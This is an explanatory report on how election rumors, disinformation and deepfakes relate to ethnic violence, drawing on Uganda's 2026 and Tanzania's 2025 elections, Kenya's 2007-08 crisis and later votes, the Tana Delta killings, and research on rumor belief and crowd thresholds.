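# AI-Generated Rumors and the Risk of Ethnic Violence in Contested Elections

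## What are a rumor, a deepfake and ethnic mobilization, and why do elections bring them together?

Election rumors are unverified claims about candidates, ballots, results or killings that spread around a vote. Where parties follow ethnic lines and many voters distrust the officials who count the ballots, such rumors have often come before violence, as they did in Kenya after the December 2007 election. Generative AI now lets almost anyone make a convincing fake recording of a politician's voice or a photograph of an attack that never happened. How much this adds to the danger depends a good deal on conditions that existed before the technology, several of which were present in Uganda's most recent election.

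Ugandans voted on Thursday, January 15, 2026, under a government-imposed internet blackout. On Friday evening the count was still unfinished. President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, had a wide lead, and his main challenger, the former pop singer Bobi Wine, alleged mass fraud. Wine's party then wrote on X that an army helicopter had landed in his compound in Kampala and "forcibly taken him away to an unknown destination". Reuters could not verify this, and some senior party officials said they had no confirmation, according to Citizen Digital's *Ugandan opposition leader Bobi Wine 'forcibly taken by army,' party claims*. An army spokesman dismissed the "rumours" as "designed to incite his supporters into acts of violence". But according to AFP's report in The Standard, *Where is Bobi Wine?* (2026), a man who kept a stall near the house had heard a drone and a helicopter in the night.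 AFP could not reach the party because communications were down.

On Saturday Wine wrote that soldiers and police had raided the house and cut the power, and that he had escaped. By his account, the party was right about the raid but wrong about the capture, and the police were wrong too. Their spokesperson had told reporters that Wine was at home and "not under arrest", according to The Herald's *Uganda opposition leader Bobi Wine says he escaped post-election raid* (2026).

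### Rumors, true and false

A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that people pass on because it matters to them. In the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani writes that rumors arise when people want more news than official channels supply and turn to one another for it. An impending election is one of Shibutani's examples, and censorship makes the shortage of news worse.

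In 1947, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman put a similar idea into a formula, R ~ i × a, where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because i and a multiply, a rumor needs both. People do not bother to pass on doubtful claims about trivial things, and they do not need rumors about important matters that anyone can check. Shibutani points out that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship, so the formula is more useful for naming the two variables than for calculating anything. Importance and ambiguity are both high between the close of polling and the declaration of a result.

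Rumors can become more or less accurate as they spread. In early experiments, one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and the accounts grew shorter and less accurate with each retelling. These results encouraged the view that rumors are simply errors, but people in real danger can behave differently. The sociologist Theodore Caplow studied informal news among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers tried to check what they heard, and they dropped unreliable people from the network.

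The soldiers Caplow studied passed rumors along a few regularly used paths, or rumor channels. In an East African election, a rumor channel may be a messaging group, a local-language radio station or a market. Shibutani adds that class and ethnic identity limit most social contacts, and that most rumors grow within the resulting networks. Two communities in the same town can therefore hear different news on election night.

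Tanzania's general election of October 29, 2025 produced a rumor that later proved largely right. The government shut down the internet nationwide, and the next day the country's tightly controlled media mentioned neither the unrest nor the vote count, AFP reported in The Standard's *Tanzania blackout after election chaos, deaths feared*. An opposition spokesperson said around 700 people had died, and a diplomatic source said there was credible evidence of at least 500 deaths, according to BBC News' *Hundreds feared dead in Tanzania crackdown on election protests* (2025). The UN human rights office could vouch for at least ten deaths. Tanzania's foreign minister said that the government had "no figures" and that the security forces had not used excessive force, the German broadcaster DW reported.

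Six months later, the government's own commission of inquiry counted at least 518 dead and more than 800 people with gunshot wounds. Its chairman thought the true toll was higher because some families had buried relatives without taking them to a morgue, according to Associated Press' *Tanzania postelection inquiry shows 518 people died in last year's violence* (2026). The count shows that it would have been a mistake to dismiss every unverified claim that week as false, though the commission could not confirm claims of mass graves. Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) objects that the commission has not published its full report.

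### Misinformation, disinformation and fakes

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms, nearly all of which include falsehood. If Wine's own account is true, both the report of his capture and the police statement that he was at home are misinformation.

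Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive. The Institute for Security Studies' *Uganda's Digital Duel Reveals the Latest Election Manipulation Tactics* (2026) describes how rival political networks in Uganda each ran deceptive online campaigns.

The same story can be disinformation, misinformation and a rumor on the same evening. A party operative who invents a story about stolen ballot boxes is spreading disinformation, while an aunt who believes it and forwards it to the family group is spreading misinformation. In both cases, the story is also a rumor until somebody checks the boxes. People trying to prevent a riot can seldom establish intent in time, but they can often find out within the hour whether anyone has verified the story.

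Synthetic media are audio, images, video or text that people make or alter with generative AI. The Ugandan networks used them, but many synthetic media deceive nobody. For example, a party might use an image generator to make a cartoon of a candidate.

A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that passes for a record of a real person or event. Deepfakes that attributed false statements to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, circulated amid the tensions in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*. Definitions differ in ways that matter for ethnic violence. The definition in Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* is limited to video in which machine learning blends or generates human bodies and faces. It covers a forged video of a speech, but not a forged voice note or an invented photograph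 of a burning church. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes audio, covers places and events as well as people, and applies to content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

A cheapfake is real material that someone makes misleading without AI, by editing it, captioning it falsely or reusing it from another place or time. Paris and Donovan, who coined the term, mention slowed footage and footage of one event relabeled as another. Benabid recounts that after Niger's 2023 coup, recycled images and misleading context were enough to shape hostile perceptions of France, with little use of sophisticated deepfakes. Software that looks for traces of AI won't find any in a genuine photograph with a false caption, so it seems better to keep cheapfakes separate from synthetic disinformation, although Benabid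 counts them as a form of it. Forgeries also make it easier for people with something to hide to dismiss true evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

### Ethnic mobilization

Ethnic mobilization means bringing people to act together, by voting, protesting or fighting, as members of an ethnic group. Most of it is ordinary politics, such as a candidate touring the home region and urging "our people" to register and vote. But the same loyalties, and often the same organizers and phone lists, can also bring young men out to man roadblocks, as happened in Kenya in 2007-08. A rumor that a neighboring community is arming gives even people who don't care about the election a reason to act as members of their group.

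### Electoral violence

Electoral violence has no agreed definition, but here it means violence that people use to influence an election, or that its conduct or result provokes. The political scientist Kristine Höglund, quoted in the ACE Project's *Preventing Election-related Violence*, distinguishes it from other political violence by its timing, during the election period, and its motive, to influence the electoral process. Read strictly, that motive excludes much of the violence that can follow a disputed result, because a man who burns his neighbor's shop after the announcement is probably not trying to change the tally. The second part of the definition used here covers such attacks.

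Before the vote, violence mostly affects who can campaign and who dares to turn out. Clashes at opposition rallies marred Uganda's campaign, and the United Nations described "widespread repression and intimidation". On polling day, voters, officials and polling stations become targets. Tanzania's unrest began on polling day. Protesters burned polling stations and government buildings, and police reportedly fired live ammunition, according to International IDEA's *Tanzania* (2025). After the vote, people fight over the count or take revenge for it. The causes can date from long before the campaign. The ACE Project's *Factors that may trigger electoral violence* divides the electoral process into eight phases, starting with the legal framework. Leaving a community's villages off the voter register months before the vote, for example, can lead to a dispute.

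The perpetrators may be the state, party militias or neighbors. The state is the most common perpetrator worldwide, and often the most brutal. Party militias are organized groups that use force on behalf of a candidate or party, whether or not anyone can prove they were ordered to. Neighbors are civilians who attack people they live among. Ethnic rumor plays its most obvious role in violence by neighbors.

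Real events do not always fit these categories neatly. In the Ugandan town of Butambala, people died in the early hours after polling day. The police said that machete-wielding opposition "goons", whom the local member of parliament had organized, attacked a police station and a tallying center, and that officers killed seven in self-defense. The member of parliament, Muwanga Kivumbi, said that security forces broke into his house at about 3 a.m. and shot dead ten people who were waiting for results. Whether a party gang started the violence or the state committed a massacre depends on which account is true, and Reuters could not confirm the circumstances. The Chanzo's *Tanzania Inquiry Blames Planned Attacks for Election Violence* (2026) reports that the Tanzanian commission concluded the unrest was a coordinated effort to disrupt the polls, and that opposition parties called this a cover-up.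 But the commission also reported allegations from victims and witnesses that security officers had shot people in their homes.

Data on election violence also depend on how researchers define it. The review article *Conceptualizing Election-Related Violence* argues that how scholars define perpetrator, motive and timing affects which causes they emphasize. UCDP's *DECO codebook 1.0* compares several datasets that differ in what they cover. The codebook's own dataset, Deadly Electoral Conflict, records events by place and day from 1989 to 2017, but it includes only deadly events, so it leaves out a night of beatings in which no one dies. Another, Electoral Contention and Violence, includes nonviolent events but omits the rich countries of the OECD and stops in 2012. The V-Dem project's figures cover whole countries and years, so they can't show whether a rumor came the day before an attack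 or the day after.

### What raises the stakes

When most members of each ethnic group back the same candidate, an election resembles a census. Persuasion wins few votes, so the result depends on who registers, who turns out and whose ballots count. A claim that officials stuffed ballot boxes in the rival's home region is therefore about something that could have changed the result. It also sounds like an accusation against everyone who lives there.

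In a winner-takes-all presidency, a candidate with just over half the votes gets the whole office. In many countries, that includes the power to appoint ministers and police chiefs, and a large say over land, public jobs and contracts. A runner-up with 49 percent may get nothing until the next election, whereas under a coalition government the losing bloc might still hold some ministries. Supporters who expect years of exclusion have more reason to fight over a result they might otherwise accept.

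The electoral commission is supposed to settle disputes over the result. If half the country believes that the president controls the commission, they will treat its announcement as one more unverified claim, and no other body has a count that both sides will accept. Outside observers can help only if they are able to do their work. In Uganda, the commission declared Museveni the winner after 48 hours, with 71.65 percent. The head of the East African Community's observer mission said that the blackout had directly affected how the mission compiled and analyzed its field reports, according to Michigan Public's *Uganda's longtime leader declared winner in disputed vote* (2026).

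In Allport and Postman's terms, ethnic voting and an all-or-nothing presidency raise the importance of any claim about the vote count, while a distrusted electoral commission keeps the evidence ambiguous. Violence is still far from certain. Ghana has a strong presidency and regions that vote along ethnic lines, and the winner of its 2008 run-off led by less than half a percentage point. Power still changed hands peacefully, probably in part because people trusted the officials who counted the votes.

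### Which of these countries are democracies

A fragile electoral democracy is a state with competitive elections whose courts, police or electoral body are too weak or distrusted to settle a dispute peacefully. Kenya is the obvious example. But several countries where election rumors have mattered are not democracies by the best-known measures.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates political systems using the judgments of thousands of country experts. Its annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), classifies a state as an electoral democracy if it holds free and fair multiparty elections and has satisfactory freedom of expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the executive but falls short of those conditions. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the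 executive. If a country's margin of error crosses a boundary between categories, the report marks it as borderline.

| V-Dem category for 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Electoral democracy | Ghana, Nepal, South Africa, Sri Lanka |
| Electoral democracy, borderline | Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria |
| Electoral autocracy, borderline | Indonesia, Zambia |
| Electoral autocracy | Ethiopia, India, Pakistan, Philippines, Tanzania, Uganda |
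| Closed autocracy | Bangladesh |

The labels of borderline countries deserve little weight. Democracy Without Borders notes that this edition reclassified Nigeria as a democracy and Zambia as a non-democracy. Bangladesh is at the bottom because an unelected interim government ran it throughout 2025. The categories are also broad. India, where governing parties do lose elections, is in the same row as Tanzania, where the two main opposition parties could not run in 2025 and the president won 97.7 percent of the vote.

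The label matters in practice for Tanzania, Uganda and Ethiopia because the state there is often the main perpetrator of electoral violence. State pressure can continue long after the count. Six months after Uganda's vote, the UN human rights office described an opposition figure under arrest, a suspended organization and a silenced news outlet, according to allAfrica's *Ouganda* (2026). In such a state, the greater danger is that security forces will shoot protesters and then deny it, rather than that two communities will fight over a close result. News of the shooting will at first be a rumor, and the officials best placed to confirm it will have the most to lose if they do.

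## How did rumors feed ethnic violence in East Africa before generative AI?

Kenya's election of December 27, 2007 is the region's best-documented case of rumor and ethnic violence. At the time, text messaging was about the most advanced tool ordinary Kenyans had for spreading false stories. President Mwai Kibaki, who belonged to the country's largest ethnic group, the Kikuyu, was seeking a second term. His challenger, Raila Odinga, a Luo from western Kenya, led the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM). Most Kalenjin, who dominate much of the Rift Valley, also backed ODM. More than 1,100 people died in the violence in the two months after the vote. Police shot some of them, and gangs hacked or burned others to death because of their ethnicity.

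### The count

Each polling station filled in a results form, a returning officer in each of the 210 constituencies added up the forms, and a center in Nairobi added up the constituency totals. An official review led by Johann Kriegler, a retired South African judge, found mistakes at every level, according to the summary *Kriegler and Waki Reports on 2007 Elections*. The electoral commission's chairman admitted that its database disagreed with the official forms in 32 constituencies, and in another case the commission gave a seat in parliament to a candidate who had lost. In both parties' strongholds, supporters threw rival agents out of polling stations. Nobody showed Kriegler's team an instance of tampering at the Nairobi center, but the team concluded that it could not rely on any of the commission's figures.

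Voters at home knew none of this. For three days they watched party leaders quarrel on live television in the tallying hall as results arrived late. ODM refused to take its complaint to the courts, where five new judges had started a few days earlier. Late in the afternoon of December 30, the commission declared Kibaki the winner. Within an hour he had taken the oath, and smoke was rising from homes in Kibera, a large Nairobi slum, according to BBC World Service Trust's *The Kenyan 2007 elections and their aftermath* (2008). Kriegler's team thought the strange, hurried ending fed rumors about the commission and contributed significantly to the violence.

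The government then banned live news broadcasts. Bitange Ndemo, the top civil servant at the information ministry, later defended the ban, saying that live pictures from the hall had inflamed people. Macharia Gaitho, who chaired the editors' guild, said that cutting the broadcasts did more harm because viewers began to wonder what was going on. The BBC World Service Trust agreed with Gaitho, since rumors kept spreading by text message. In Allport and Postman's terms, the ban made the evidence more ambiguous when the subject mattered most.

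### The message about Ruto

On December 31, a text message spread falsely claiming that William Ruto had been killed. Ruto, now Kenya's president, was then the most powerful Kalenjin politician in Odinga's party. In Arizona Public Radio's *Fearing Election Turmoil, Kenyans Seek A Tech Solution*, a man in the Rift Valley who gave his name only as Alex recalled that the message went around in the morning, and that by five o'clock people were fleeing with their belongings and "the houses were being torched".

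The false claim that morning may not have caused the arson that evening. Alex was speaking five years later, when he worked for Umati, a project that searched social media for dangerous speech. More important, the attacks had already begun. A businesswoman from the Eldoret area testified that the violence there started on December 28, and that men broke into her house at night, raped her and burned her with the food she was cooking. Cornelius Korir, the Catholic bishop of Eldoret, had opened his church compound to people fleeing, and it was full by the evening of December 31. On December 29, the day before the result, the intelligence service had listed the places in the district where it expected violence if Kibaki won.

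So the message did not start the violence in the Rift Valley. It may have brought out men who had stayed at home until then, or given men already on the roads a stronger reason to be there. Testing this would require knowing whether the villages that received the message early also burned early, and nobody seems to have collected that information.

Other messages warned of imminent attacks by one group or another. In January a Red Cross spokesman, quoted in Global Voices' *Kenya* through a Kenyan blog, said these texts were raising tension. A similar rumor may have preceded the most notorious killing of the crisis. On New Year's Day attackers set fire to a church at Kiambaa, near Eldoret, where Kikuyu families had taken shelter, and more than 30 people died. A witness told official investigators that local councillors had spread a story that the church was full of Mungiki, members of a Kikuyu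 gang, who had come from Central Province to attack the Nandi, a Kalenjin people who lived nearby. If the witness was right, the councillors were spreading disinformation, and they didn't need technology to do it.

Many messages expressed hatred without making a factual claim that could be checked. The journalist David Ohito reported that Kriegler's team found hate speech at rallies and in leaflets, emails and the parties' own text messages. In *Killer SMS*, Adams (2012) recalls messages that called on one group to "exterminate" another, and a phone company's mass appeal for peace that did little to counter them. An email of January 18 asked Kalenjin families to arm themselves and, if they could afford it, to bring two armed warriors from the countryside and house them.

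### Local-language radio

Kenya's first private local-language radio station, the Kikuyu-language Kameme FM, opened in 2000, and by 2007 such stations had 27 percent of the radio market. They hired presenters for their command of the language, seldom for journalism training, and had them run live phone-in shows.

Bruce-Lockhart reports in *From Hate Speech to Self-Censorship* that speakers on the Kalenjin station Kass FM called on the "people of the milk", meaning the Kalenjin, to "cut the grass" and get rid of the "weeds", meaning the Kikuyu. Caesar Handa, whose company monitored the media during the election for the United Nations Development Programme, told the BBC World Service Trust that he had heard no clear instructions to kill, only coded ones, mostly from callers. He still believed the stations had helped escalate the violence, because an opinion gains authority when it is broadcast.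 He also noticed that some stations reported the Kiambaa fire in a flat tone and others with great emotion, depending on their audience, and that they switched tones when the victims came from the other side.

Adam Mynott, who covered the crisis for the BBC, thought the criticism of these stations was overdone and saw little evidence of a planned hate campaign. Their broadcasts also varied from week to week. On February 7, Kass FM urged listeners to help human rights monitors with their inquiries. Eleven days later, it warned listeners to be very careful about answering investigators' questions.

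The argument is hard to settle because hardly anyone can produce the recordings. The commission of inquiry into the violence, chaired by the Kenyan appeal judge Philip Waki, asked the ministry, the regulator, the national human rights body and the monitoring company for tapes, but received none from the weeks around the vote. A district official who blamed the stations admitted that he had not monitored them and did not understand Kalenjin. The commission did receive two concrete examples from other stations. In Nakuru, a broadcast compared the Kikuyu to a mongoose ready to eat chickens and described other groups as animals of the forest unable to lead the country. In Kisumu, a caller demanded the removal of outsiders from the town. Many witnesses told the commission that Kass FM and three Kikuyu stations had spread hate speech, but the commission regretted that it had no transcripts to check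 their accounts against. *The Role of the Media in Promoting Peace During Elections in Africa* wrongly presents this testimony as the commission's finding.

### From Kibera to Naivasha

Kibera's ethnic groups lived largely in separate areas, so two accounts of the same night could easily circulate a few hundred meters apart. Kikuyu dominated Laini Saba and Soweto, Luhya lived mainly in Mashimoni and Lindi, and Odinga's Luo supporters had their own strongholds. Luo and Luhya tenants already resented their Kikuyu landlords. After the election result was announced, rioters burned down Toi Market, where more than 3,000 traders had worked, and tore up the railway to Uganda, which runs through the slum. Many of Odinga's supporters believed that Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, had helped Kibaki rig the vote, which Museveni denied. In mid-January ODM accused the government of importing troops,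 and in Kisumu rumors turned people against Ugandans.

In Kibera, Pamoja FM, a community station with a range of five kilometers and about 20 volunteers, broadcast appeals for calm every evening. About 50 young men who disliked the program surrounded one of its presenters, Tola Nyatta, who spent ten minutes explaining it to them before they calmed down.

The second wave of killing began after Kikuyu who had fled the Rift Valley reached Central Province and the towns of Nakuru and Naivasha with accounts of what had happened to them. Gangs there attacked Luo, Luhya and Kalenjin residents in revenge. Naivasha's prison, which had taken in about 50 women and children on December 31, was sheltering around 10,000 people by February 2. Attackers in the town forcibly circumcised men. A Global Voices reader recalled that before the vote, Kikuyu had passed around a text message saying no uncircumcised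 "boy" could ever be president, a jibe at Odinga, whose community does not traditionally circumcise. The Kisumu radio caller who wanted outsiders removed began by saying "Our people are dying in Naivasha and Nakuru", which was true, so a fact-checker could only have confirmed it.

### The dead and the displaced

The usual figure for deaths is 1,133, which Human Rights Watch's *Turning Pebbles* (2011) treats as a minimum. Africa Portal (2023) gives about 1,200 and Inside Story more than 1,300. Estimates of how many people fled vary much more. The government counted 350,000, while Adams puts the total above 600,000. Families who never entered a camp may account for part of the gap. The western province of Nyanza alone received 126,821 people, most of whom moved in with relatives or friends.

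Police killed at least 405 people, more than a third of the commonly cited death toll. The share varied by region. In Western Province, doctors examined 98 bodies and found that 74 had died of gunshot wounds. At the main hospital in Kisumu the proportion was about 90 percent. In Nairobi it was 23 of 125, according to The Star's *Most PEV victims were shot by police* (2020). So in much of the west, where Odinga's supporters filled the streets, police gunfire caused most of the deaths. Ethnic rumor explains fewer of the deaths there than in the Rift Valley, although distrust of the vote count had brought the crowds out. By 2011 courts had convicted people of only two of the murders, and Human Rights Watch found that police officers had escaped punishment.

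### What the inquiries established

On February 28, 2008, Kibaki and Odinga agreed to share power, after mediation by Kofi Annan, the former United Nations secretary-general. The deal led to Waki's commission, which had little time, received its extensions piecemeal and had to cancel hearings in seven towns. It concluded that the violence was spontaneous in some places and organized in others, often with politicians and business leaders involved, and that in some areas rioting over the election result had turned into coordinated attacks.

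Its evidence of planning in the northern Rift Valley was partly circumstantial. Attackers blocked roads with felled trees and boulders, burned farms with petrol in places far apart, and arrived from miles away, which suggested that somebody was paying for transport and food. Intelligence reports were more specific. One from October 30, 2007, said that a former member of parliament had told people near Eldoret to get rid of the "madoadoa", or spots, a word for outsiders. Later reports described payments to Kalenjin youths and weapons training. But several officials and Kalenjin witnesses said that Kalenjin men could mobilize for war without planning because their culture prepared them for it. Ruto rejected that idea in his testimony, saying "there is no DNA for people to fight".

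The commission judged that its evidence fell short of criminal proof. It therefore sealed the names of the main suspects in an envelope and recommended a special tribunal, or the International Criminal Court if Kenya failed to create one.

In its own 2008 report, the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state watchdog, concluded that politicians had largely instigated the violence by inciting hatred before and after the vote. It publicly named suspects, including serving and former cabinet ministers from both main parties, according to Nation's *Revealed*. The Human Rights House Foundation (2008) noted that the report would not have the legal protection that covered Waki's inquiry. Prosecutors in The Hague found that proving who gave an order was much harder than naming a suspect.

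Kenya never set up the tribunal, and the case went to the International Criminal Court. In September 2013 the court put Ruto and Joshua Sang, a Kass FM presenter, on trial for murder, forcible transfer and persecution. Prosecutors alleged that Sang had let attackers advertise meetings on his show, had broadcast coded instructions and had spread rumors of murdered Kalenjin to escalate the violence. Sang denied broadcasting hate speech. Bruce-Lockhart points out that the case had visible weaknesses from the start, since few transcripts survived and most of the inflammatory language had come from guests. In April 2016 two of the three judges stopped the trial before the defense had presented its case. They vacated the charges without acquitting either man, which left prosecutors free to try again. One of those judges, Chile Eboe-Osuji, wrote that witness interference and political meddling had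 tainted the proceedings. The charges against Uhuru Kenyatta, a politician on Kibaki's side, had already collapsed in 2014. No court has therefore decided whether a broadcast or a rumor caused any of these killings.

### Land, militias and the case against the text message

Electoral violence in the Rift Valley predates mobile phones and private radio in local languages. An official inquiry counted 779 deaths in the clashes of the early 1990s. The woman who was attacked near Eldoret in December 2007 had lost her house and stock in 1992, and attackers had burned her hand and breast in 2002.

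Witnesses disagreed about the underlying cause of the violence. Much of the farmland had belonged to white settlers, and after independence families from several communities bought plots there, which many Kalenjin and Maasai long resented. The province's chief administrator told Waki's commission that elections were only an excuse for fighting over land, while Ruto told it that "land is just an excuse." Both men had an interest in their answers, since the first makes the violence look like an old local quarrel and the second draws attention away from Kalenjin claims to Kikuyu farms. The commission itself emphasized the militias that grew out of the 1990s clashes. These groups had never been disbanded, and leaders could call on them again.

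The anthropologist Susan Hirsch, in *Putting Hate Speech in Context*, argues that journalists and scholars "perhaps over-emphasized" the text messages because they were new and shocking. She says the root causes were the disputed result, earlier electoral disputes, inequality, economic decline and conflicts over land and power. She adds that words alone do not kill, since people also need weapons and at least some organization. But she thinks the messages probably incited some individuals and may have helped leaders carry out plans on a large scale. In her view, ordinary people forwarded them because the Kenyan state had punished political speech for decades, and saying something outrageous had come to feel like defiance.

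Hirsch seems right about where the violence came from, but her argument is weaker on its timing and targets. A land dispute can explain why Kalenjin and Kikuyu farmers were enemies in 2007, but not why a crowd chose that church on that morning. A story about gang members hiding inside could explain that choice. *Digitally Networked Technology in Kenya's 2007-2008 Post-Election Crisis* describes the same phone networks as a catalyst both for mob violence and for citizens' efforts to document it.

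### The Tana Delta, 2012-13

Five years later, killings in a remote part of the coast let researchers see more closely how rumors travel between hostile villages. The Tana Delta is home to the Pokomo, who are mostly Christian farmers, and the Orma, who are Muslim cattle herders. The two groups compete for the river. Farmers accuse herders of letting cattle trample crops, and herders accuse farmers of stealing the cattle. Between August 2012 and January 2013, during the campaign for the March 2013 election, a series of massacres killed about 170 people. Attackers from the Pokomo village of Ngao killed 31 men, women and children in the Orma village of Kipao, and the defenders killed eight attackers. The killing stopped only when the government sent in a large security force. Prosecutors charged a junior minister with incitement.

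The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organization that works to prevent mass atrocities, went to the delta in 2013 and later ran a service there that checked rumors for residents. *Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015) reports the organization's surveys of 12 villages, in which 71 percent of respondents believed that misinformation had contributed to the violence. These were opinions formed after the event and given to an organization that worked on rumors. The sample was also not fully random, because in some villages the chief called a meeting and the interviewers questioned volunteers. But the respondents had lived through the killings, and most of the villages had suffered in them.

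Many respondents felt well informed about national affairs but almost completely uninformed about their own county, including the next village. Some villages knew very little about others within sight of them. The delta had no radio station or newspaper, and national broadcasters, whom people trusted partly because they stood outside local politics, seldom covered the area unless there was a massacre. Most respondents also said they trusted information less when it came from a member of another ethnic group. In the first survey, 61 percent had heard something in the past year that they thought was not completely true, and only about half of those had tried to check it.

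In August 2015 the researchers mapped one rumor as reports came in. A fisherman had disappeared, and people feared murder. The first report came from the village of Nduru. By the second day the story had reached Ozi, so far away that it had probably spread by phone. By the third it had crossed the river in the east and traveled along a busy road to Ngao in the west. It reached Kipao only on the fourth day. Kipao is very close to Ngao, but the two villages barely spoke, and the researchers think the news came from Oda, which has a larger Orma population. Their map records when people reported the story, which may be later than when they heard it. The core of the rumor was true. By the fifth day someone had found the fisherman's body, and officials were using the service to give out the facts and appeal for calm.

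Rumors also changed as they traveled. Boyd and colleagues describe how a fight between a few people often became a battle between communities, with several dead, by the time the news reached more distant villages. Both rumors and clashes varied by season. Clashes were more common in the dry months, when herders brought cattle toward the river. Milder rumors were less common during planting and harvest, when, one elder explained, "people are too busy and tired to gossip."

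Some villagers invented or passed on alarms for a purpose. In June 2014, a report from Ngao cited tire tracks from unseen vehicles as proof that trucks were carrying weapons to Kipao. In March 2015, people near Ngao reported strangers planting bombs, and the authorities set up a police camp nearby. Kipao's residents then complained that the government was working with Ngao. The researchers interpret such reports as attempts to gain protection or have the police act against a rival. They also warn against dismissing these reports, because villagers who invent a threat may still be afraid.

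### Kenya's later elections

The 2013 election did not bring the national violence many had feared. Kenyatta and Ruto, whom international prosecutors had accused of organizing attacks for opposite sides, ran together and won. Their alliance put most Kikuyu and Kalenjin voters in the same camp, which is probably the biggest reason the Rift Valley stayed calm. Odinga took his complaint to a new Supreme Court and accepted its ruling against him. Hate speech almost vanished from radio and newspapers, though Bruce-Lockhart reports that some critics thought journalists had kept the calm by playing down doubts about the result. The authorities also vetted bulk political text messages. Threats and incitement moved to social media, where monitors recorded them in large numbers.

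In 2017 the same candidates met again. Days before the vote, Chris Msando, who managed the electoral commission's technology, was tortured and murdered, and false news clips with CNN and BBC logos circulated online. Odinga claimed that hackers had altered the results. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of irregularities, and Odinga boycotted the rerun. Around a hundred people died over the whole period, most of them killed by police in opposition areas such as Kisumu and the Nairobi slums. This violence was much more like that in the west in 2008 than that around Eldoret.

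The 2022 race was closer than either earlier race. Ruto beat Odinga by less than two percentage points, and four of the seven electoral commissioners disowned the result. But the commission had posted images of the polling stations' results forms online, so newspapers, parties and members of the public could add up the votes themselves. The Supreme Court upheld the result, and protests were brief. In January 2022, at a rally in Eldoret, a senator allied with Ruto had urged the crowd to remove the "madoadoa", the same word that intelligence officers had reported from the district before the 2007 vote. Video of the speech spread nationally, police arrested the senator, and Eldoret stayed calm through the count.

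## When does a rumor lead to violence, and when does it come to nothing?

Calls to remove the "madoadoa" came before mass killing around Eldoret in 2007, but also before a calm election there in 2022. Rumors, too, are sometimes followed by violence and sometimes not. Before a rumor can lead to an attack, some people have to take it seriously, expect others to act on it, and then act themselves. The process can stop at any of these points. A whole village may believe that its neighbors are arming and still stay indoors because nobody wants to go out alone. A man may also join a mob without believing the rumor, because he wants his neighbor's cattle.

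### Who believes a rumor

In 2012, interviewers visited people at home in two regions with long-running insurgencies, southern Thailand and the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. They interviewed 1,600 people in the Thai conflict zone, 400 in a comparatively peaceful area and 1,500 in Mindanao, according to Poynter (2017). In each country they asked people whether they had heard, and whether they believed, one rumor about security and one about the economy.

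Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017) report in *Rumor Has It* that people were more likely to believe a rumor if it fitted their view of the world, if they felt threatened, and if they had heard it before. They detected no difference by education, income, age or gender. People of different backgrounds who fear the same enemy may therefore believe the same rumor.

A single round of interviews can't show whether hearing a rumor repeatedly and feeling threatened lead people to believe it, or whether believing it comes first. People who believe a story may remember hearing it more often, and believing that an attack is coming is itself a reason to feel threatened. Greenhill and Oppenheim also found that people who accepted rumors more readily tended to think the conflict could not be resolved, but either belief could have influenced the other. Oppenheim said the surveys left open how much extreme insecurity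 changes what people believe, which is what we most need to know about the night after a disputed vote count.

Research on behavior also suggests that prior views matter. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) cites a study of Nazi radio by Adena and colleagues, which found that the broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities where anti-Semitism had a long history, but had the opposite effect where it had been weak. Another study it cites found that the arrival of broadband in the United States raised racial hate crime only in areas that already had more racism.

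People in danger try to check what they hear. *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (Schon 2020) draws on more than 200 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey. The refugees had compared new information with what they already knew, considered who was telling them, and discussed it with others. Usually they still could not separate evidence from rival leaders' stories about the war, but their efforts limited what those leaders could get people to accept.

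*Seeing is disbelieving* argues that belief in wartime falsehoods depends partly on how close people are to the events. People nearby may be the most frightened, but they can also go and look. A false report of a burned village should therefore last longer in a town 50 kilometers away than in the next village, unless the two villages are on opposite sides of the conflict and nobody travels between them, as in the Tana Delta.

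### Why a crowd needs to see others move

Rioting is most dangerous for the first few rioters, because the police can easily pick them out. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple mathematical model around this fact, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. An instigator has a threshold of 0. A cautious person with a job to lose might have a threshold of 80 or 90.

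In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

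The share of the crowd rioting at time t, r(t), follows the rule r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 percent are rioting now, everybody with a threshold of 60 percent or less will be rioting a moment later. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Small changes can have large effects in more realistic crowds too. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, a crowd of 100 ends up with about six rioters when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly 100 when it is just over.

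Granovetter also applies thresholds to the spread of rumors, since some people will not repeat a story until they have heard it from several others. Rumors can also affect who riots. If people hear that the other side will attack tonight, staying at home looks more dangerous, and their thresholds for joining a riot fall. If they hear falsely that young men from the next estate have already set out, they overestimate the number of rioters and may go out to join them before any riot has begun.

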